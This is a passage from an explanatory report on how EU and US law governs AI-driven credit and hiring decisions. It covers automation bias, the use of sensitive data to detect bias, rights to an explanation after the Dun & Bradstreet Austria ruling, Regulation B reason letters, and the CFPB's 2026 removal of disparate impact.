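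In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness of this bias rather than regulate the risk directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A deployer controls many of those conditions, such as how many cases each loan officer must decide in a day. The results of the test on past loans described earlier would be better evidence of oversight than a training certificate.

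### Sensitive data for finding bias

An EU lender may compare a model's results for men and women under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law places much tighter restrictions on "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Inferring ethnicity from names does not avoid these restrictions, because the EU's highest court has also treated data that indirectly reveal such characteristics as sensitive.

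The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use these data to detect and correct bias, and only in exceptional cases. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Because Article 4a belongs to a chapter already in force, a lender does not have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

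To use sensitive data, the lender must show that it cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access, and record why the processing was necessary. It may not let other parties receive or access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

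Article 4a's restriction on sharing data with an "other party" could prevent a lender from uploading borrowers' ethnicity to a hosted monitoring service. A vendor might argue that it is not an "other party" when it processes data only on the lender's instructions, but Article 4a makes no explicit exception for this. It would be safer for the lender to compare ethnic groups on its own machines and send the vendor only group totals. Having to delete the ethnicity data also makes monthly monitoring difficult. The lender could keep dated, anonymous totals and collect new ethnicity data when it had good reason for another check.

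For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. It removes a legal obstacle to checking, but a company can still avoid finding out by not collecting the data.

### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can learn about automated credit decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her it had given certain personal data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested she had very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had indicated the opposite.

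The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must explain these concisely and in a form the person can understand, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. The person must be able to tell which of their personal data the company used. The Court added that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

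A chart of SHAP scores does not show what would have changed a decision. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and predicts 24% for an applicant who owes £12,000. SHAP might give debt a score of +9 points, but that does not show how much less debt would have been enough. By rerunning the model, the lender can find that the risk would have been 19% with a debt of £8,000. The lender's letter should say this and name the other features the model used, such as the applicant's postcode, which the applicant might otherwise never learn about.

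The words "actually applied" may make it difficult to adequately explain a decision that a language model makes alone. If the lender let its hiring assistant reject applicants automatically, the reasons the assistant wrote would not establish which principles it had followed. Replaying an application with one detail changed provides better evidence, but only about that detail.

Companies also cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming that it contains trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A lender that buys a credit model should therefore make sure its contract lets it disclose the necessary details.

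The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

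Neither attributions nor traces can fully show what role a system played. If recruiters follow the assistant's recommendation in 97% of cases, the lender should not tell a rejected applicant that the assistant merely offers advice. The lender can calculate this figure only if it records the recruiters' decisions as well as the assistant's recommendations.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

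For decades, US lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The lender in this report might not have to send such a letter to a new customer who accepts a lower limit than they asked for, because Regulation B treats the lower offer as a counteroffer rather than a refusal. If the lender cut an existing customer's limit because of a prediction, it would usually have to give reasons.

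In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB explained that these rules apply however complex the lender's model is. It also warned that explanation tools only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The CFPB withdrew the circulars in May 2025 but not the regulation, so lenders still have to give the real reasons, with less official advice on how to find them.

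To turn attributions into reasons, a lender typically ranks the features that counted against the applicant, combines related ones, and states the highest-ranked ones in plain words. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. For a simple points-based scorecard, these comparisons amount to calculating marginal SHAP scores with different background data.

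Suppose an applicant has a predicted risk of 30%. The average is 10% among all applicants and 18% among those who only just passed. The scores, in percentage points, might be:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | +9 | +2 |
| Length of credit history | +6 | +4 |
| Income | +4 | +5 |
| Postcode | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +20 | +12 |

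If the lender reports the top two features, the first comparison produces a letter citing debt and credit history, and the second produces one citing income and credit history. Debt counts for little in the second comparison because people who only just passed also tend to have large debts. Both letters could be lawful, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to improve.

Correlated features can hide an important reason. A larger model might have separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, each adding 3 points to the risk, and four other features that add 4 or 5 points each. A letter listing the top four reasons would then omit late payments, although together they add 9 points. The lender should group such features before ranking them.

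The reasons a lender gives can also conceal discrimination. If the lender used the earlier model, which is based on sex and credit history, it would tell the women it refused that their credit histories were too short, although it would have accepted men with equally short ones. A woman could not discover this from her letter, and a regulator would have to compare her treatment with that of similar men to detect it.

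Letters are more reliable for finding errors in the data, because applicants know their own histories and can ask the lender to correct its records.

### Comparing groups after the change to Regulation B

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Because the regulation recognised disparate impact, lenders had a strong legal reason to compare groups and look for fairer versions of a model.

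The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B on 21 July 2026. It had already stopped using the idea in practice, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and had told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

Supporters consider this a return to the law as Congress wrote it. Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the CFPB's point that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate impact under every anti-discrimination law. The CFPB also argued that ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Court relied on in other statutes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that regulators had used broad theories without showing what caused a disparity. This objection has some force, since a gap in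 refusal rates between groups can come from differences in their default rates.

Critics answer that the old regulation described the test as intended by Congress, and that regulators had enforced the law that way for nearly 50 years. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeking to overturn the new rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

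Whatever Congress intended, a test of intent suits machine learning badly, because a model can learn that postcode indicates race without anyone at the lender wanting it to. The old rule could apply to such a model and still let the lender justify a gap between groups with a good business reason. Under the new rule, examining a model carefully may even create evidence against the lender that would not otherwise exist, if the lender finds that a feature works only as a proxy for race and keeps using it.

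Lenders still have legal reasons to compare groups. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them not to abandon this analysis, because disparate impact remains unlawful under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had used a college's average default rate in a way that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

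US law also limits how a lender may use protected attributes to check or correct a model. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bans lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, but a lender may ask as part of a self-test of compliance if it tells applicants that answering is voluntary. Using the answers to set a different threshold for each racial group would probably be disparate treatment, even if it made the error rates equal. It is safer to use the answers only to measure disparities, then choose among models that apply the same rules to everyone.

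### Supervision of bank models

Banks have another reason to monitor their models, because supervisors examine how they manage them. Under SR 11-7, which was the main guidance for 15 years, supervisors expected banks to check that models still worked as intended, compare predictions with outcomes, and analyse how often staff overrode the models. Performance tracing can supply much of this evidence if the bank also records the overrides.

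SR 11-7 was mainly about risks to the bank, such as financial losses and damage to its reputation. A bank could therefore monitor its overall losses closely without checking whether it wrongly refused reliable borrowers more often in one group than in another.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7 with guidance published as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a bank's loan-default model but not to a hiring assistant built on a language model. The law still applies to the excluded systems, so a bank that used a language model to refuse loans would have to give applicants specific and accurate reasons, although it would find them harder to establish.

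### Lawful but unfair

A lender could meet its duties to log, monitor and explain while running a model that many people would consider unfair. In the earlier comparison of two groups, the model wrongly flagged reliable borrowers in group B more than twice as often as those in group A. The lender could log every decision, monitor the gap every month and correctly explain each refusal. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the AI Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Discrimination laws may prohibit the gap, depending on the country, the type of loan and the lender's reasons for using the model.

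A change that makes a model fairer by one standard can still be unlawful, as separate thresholds for racial groups might be. A good explanation also does not make a decision fair. If Dun & Bradstreet had clearly told the Austrian customer that it had lowered her score because of her address, that might have satisfied her right to an explanation. She would have known what to object to, but to change the result she would have needed some other rule or a company willing to reconsider.
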